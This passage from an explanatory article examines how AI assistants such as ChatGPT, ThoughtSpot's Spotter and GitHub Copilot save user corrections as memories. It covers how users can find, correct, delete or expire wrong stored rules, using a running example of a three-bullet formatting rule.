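A stricter policy is to store nothing without a command. ThoughtSpot, which makes data-analysis software, does this for the personal memory of its assistant, Spotter. According to ThoughtSpot's *Spotter personal memory*, the assistant saves nothing about a user "unless you tell it explicitly", and it confirms each save in the conversation. *Add memory from conversations* gives "that didn't look right" as an example of a remark too vague to save, but "Always show me tables, not charts" counts as a command even without the word "remember".

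Spotter should therefore discard "Too long, cut it to three bullets". This protects the mortgage comparison, but the user with the company rule has to know about memory and think to say "always". Users may rarely give such commands, since few of the saved memories in Dash and colleagues' sample followed one.

A command also doesn't establish how widely a rule should apply. ThoughtSpot gives "Keep answers concise" as an example of a preference for the user's profile, which Spotter loads in every session. Someone who says this after one long answer could get short answers in every later session. Spotter can also store a preference for a single data model (a defined set of business data), so "When I ask about pipeline, I mean EMEA only" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) applies only to questions about that data.

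ThoughtSpot is less strict about memory shared between colleagues. If a user with the necessary permission corrects a wrong answer, Spotter can save the correction as a rule for everyone who uses that data model, even if the user didn't ask it to remember the correction. A correction meant for one report could change the answers that other people get.

### Finding the memory behind an odd answer

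Even an assistant that stores corrections carefully will save some wrong rules. To undo one, the user first has to suspect that memory shaped an answer.

Instructing models to say in one line when they have left out details can help. Cahyono tested this with a user who asked the model to keep it simple, and memory described the user as anxious and preferring short answers. With the instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers left out something critical without saying so, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without it. The instruction did much less to restore the missing content. Even with it, 58% of Gemini's answers lacked a critical item, down from 68%. A line such as "I left out some details" would at least give the mortgage customer a reason to look for the three-bullet rule.

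In ChatGPT, a "Sources" list may appear below an answer that used personal context. According to OpenAI, the list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and files, and the user may be able to open, correct or delete an item there. The list may not show everything that influenced the answer, so the three-bullet rule may have affected the answer even if it isn't listed.

Users can also test whether personalisation is affecting an answer. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, and their "Unpersonalized" setting switches off existing memories and custom instructions. If the same mortgage question gets a full comparison there and three bullets in an ordinary chat, personalisation is the likely cause. Answers vary by chance, so each version is worth trying more than once. The test doesn't show whether a memory or a custom instruction is responsible, so the user should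 check both.

Users can ask Spotter, "Why did you filter to EMEA?", and it names the saved information it applied. That explanation can be wrong, but ThoughtSpot's *Frequently asked questions for memory* also points users to a "Thinking view" that shows which memory Spotter used. Lightdash, another data-analysis tool, adds citations to its answers, each linking to a page with the memory, its scope and the evidence the system learned it from. A similar page in ChatGPT for "User prefers answers in three bullets" would show the user that the evidence was a single slide.

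### What ChatGPT's controls remove

Once the user has found the rule, ChatGPT offers several ways to change or remove it, depending on the account. They affect different copies of the information:

| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the memory summary or a saved memory | Changes what ChatGPT remembers | The original chat |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The original chat or other source |
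| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that entry | Mentions in past chats |
| Delete the chat | Removes that source | Any separate saved memory created from it |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and saved memories |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the information in the summary and turns memory off | Past chats |

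"Don't mention this again" suits a topic the user would rather not hear about, such as an old relationship, better than it suits a stored rule. ChatGPT can follow the three-bullet rule without mentioning it, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the control would also stop ChatGPT from formatting answers that way. Correcting the entry to "wanted three bullets on one slide in March" is clearer, and deleting it is more thorough.

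Even deleting a saved memory may not be final, because the presentation chat still contains "cut it to three bullets" and ChatGPT can draw on past chats. For complete removal, OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove it from anywhere else it appears, such as the summary, archived chats and files. A user who wants to keep the presentation chat can't follow this advice. Turning memory off and on again may not help either, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

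Deletion can also take time to reach every part of the system, so one more short answer soon afterward doesn't necessarily mean the deletion failed. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

### Why a complaint can leave the rule in place

Most users will probably not open the settings. They will look at the three bullets about their mortgage and type, "Why so short?" The assistant apologises and writes a full comparison. If it also learns from the complaint, its memory might now contain:

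- "User prefers answers in three bullets."
- "User wants detailed mortgage comparisons."

Both entries now affect later answers. The next mortgage question gets a detailed answer, so the user believes the problem is solved. A question about pensions still gets three bullets, because the new entry covers only mortgages. The user would have to complain again for every kind of task, and each complaint would add an exception to a rule they never wanted. If the assistant stored the complaint more broadly, as "User prefers detailed answers", the two entries would contradict each other and the model could follow only one of them.

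The complaint has this effect because it doesn't identify the rule. In *Jarvis*, only an explicit correction can replace a saved record, which stops a passing exception from erasing a lasting preference. But "Why so short?" is a question, so it would probably leave the old rule in place. Spotter replaces an entry when the user names both the old value and the new one, as in "My region is now DACH, not EMEA" (DACH means Germany, Austria and Switzerland).

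A better system would respond to the complaint by checking which memories had shaped the answer. TellOnce and MindMemOS can both revise existing entries, but the model has to pick the right one, and most of the deletions in the *DyadMem* tests were wrong. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking, "I've been keeping answers to three bullets since your presentation in March. Should I stop?" This question has a high value under the formula because the complaint has just made the rule doubtful and the user is already thinking about it.

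Without such help, the user can say, "Forget the rule about three bullets, it was only for one slide." This names the rule and explains why it was wrong. The user may still want to check what the assistant did. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only downvotes it. To delete it permanently, the user has to open the settings on GitHub.

Marking old entries as invalid doesn't guarantee that agents will ignore them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) scores agents on whether they remember current information without relying on outdated or withdrawn memories. As histories grew longer and contained more changes, the scores of two memory systems fell, MemoryOS from about 52 to 25 and Mem0 from about 40 to 20. Some of this drop reflects ordinary forgetting, but agents also relied heavily on memories that were no longer valid.

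### What expiry dates would change

An expiry date removes a wrong rule even if nobody notices it. When GitHub (2026) introduced memory for Copilot in January, every memory expired after 28 days. A wrong rule such as "User does not want tests" could have affected a developer's work for four weeks at most. But a developer with a lasting preference would have had to state it about 13 times a year.

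Suppose the benefit of four minutes and the loss of six would build up evenly over a year. A 28-day limit reduces both to about 8% of their size. At p = 0.5, storing the rule unasked loses about 0.08 minutes instead of 1, and at p = 0.8 it gains about 0.15 minutes instead of 2. The threshold stays at 0.6 because the benefit and the loss shrink in the same proportion. A fixed limit therefore protects users from an assistant that stores rules too readily, but it doesn't make doubtful corrections worth storing, and it removes most of the value of good ones.

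According to GitHub, Copilot now deletes a memory after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot confirms the memory and uses it. This favours lasting preferences that come up often, but also wrong rules that seem relevant to everything. Copilot could use "User does not want tests" every day and so never delete it, while a correct rule about a quarterly report would lapse before each report. Even a rule about a monthly report could lapse two or three days before it was needed.

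Copilot guards against this by judging whether a stored preference still applies before using it. It now stores each user's personal preferences, which apply across repositories, as well as facts about a repository. It keeps the preferences with citations that may quote the user directly. If a citation included "this script gets deleted tomorrow", Copilot would have good reason to drop the rule. GitHub doesn't report how often Copilot judges this correctly.

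At the other extreme, ThoughtSpot's *Manage memory* states that Spotter's memories never expire. This makes more sense for an assistant that saves personal preferences only on command, because a preference the user deliberately saved is more likely to last. It works less well for users who forget what they told Spotter. If they switch personal memory off, Spotter keeps the old entries and applies them again when they switch it back on.

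Expiry could also depend on the kind of memory. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how quickly each memory will go out of date. It is modelled on scrub jays, which remember what food they hid, where and when. On a test with questions about events, the system scored 2.66 points higher than Mem0. For corrections, though, the estimate would depend on the same judgement that caused the mistake, so a system that stored "three bullets" as a general preference would also estimate that it would stay valid for a long time.

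An expiry date tied to the task would work better for the slide. The user may want three bullets until the presentation is over, so a rule that lasts until then would help without causing harm later. *Jarvis* stores a validity period with each fact or preference in the user's profile, which could hold such a date. When the assistant doesn't know the date, it could ask at expiry whether the user still wants the rule, instead of deleting it silently. The user with the company policy would say yes and keep it.
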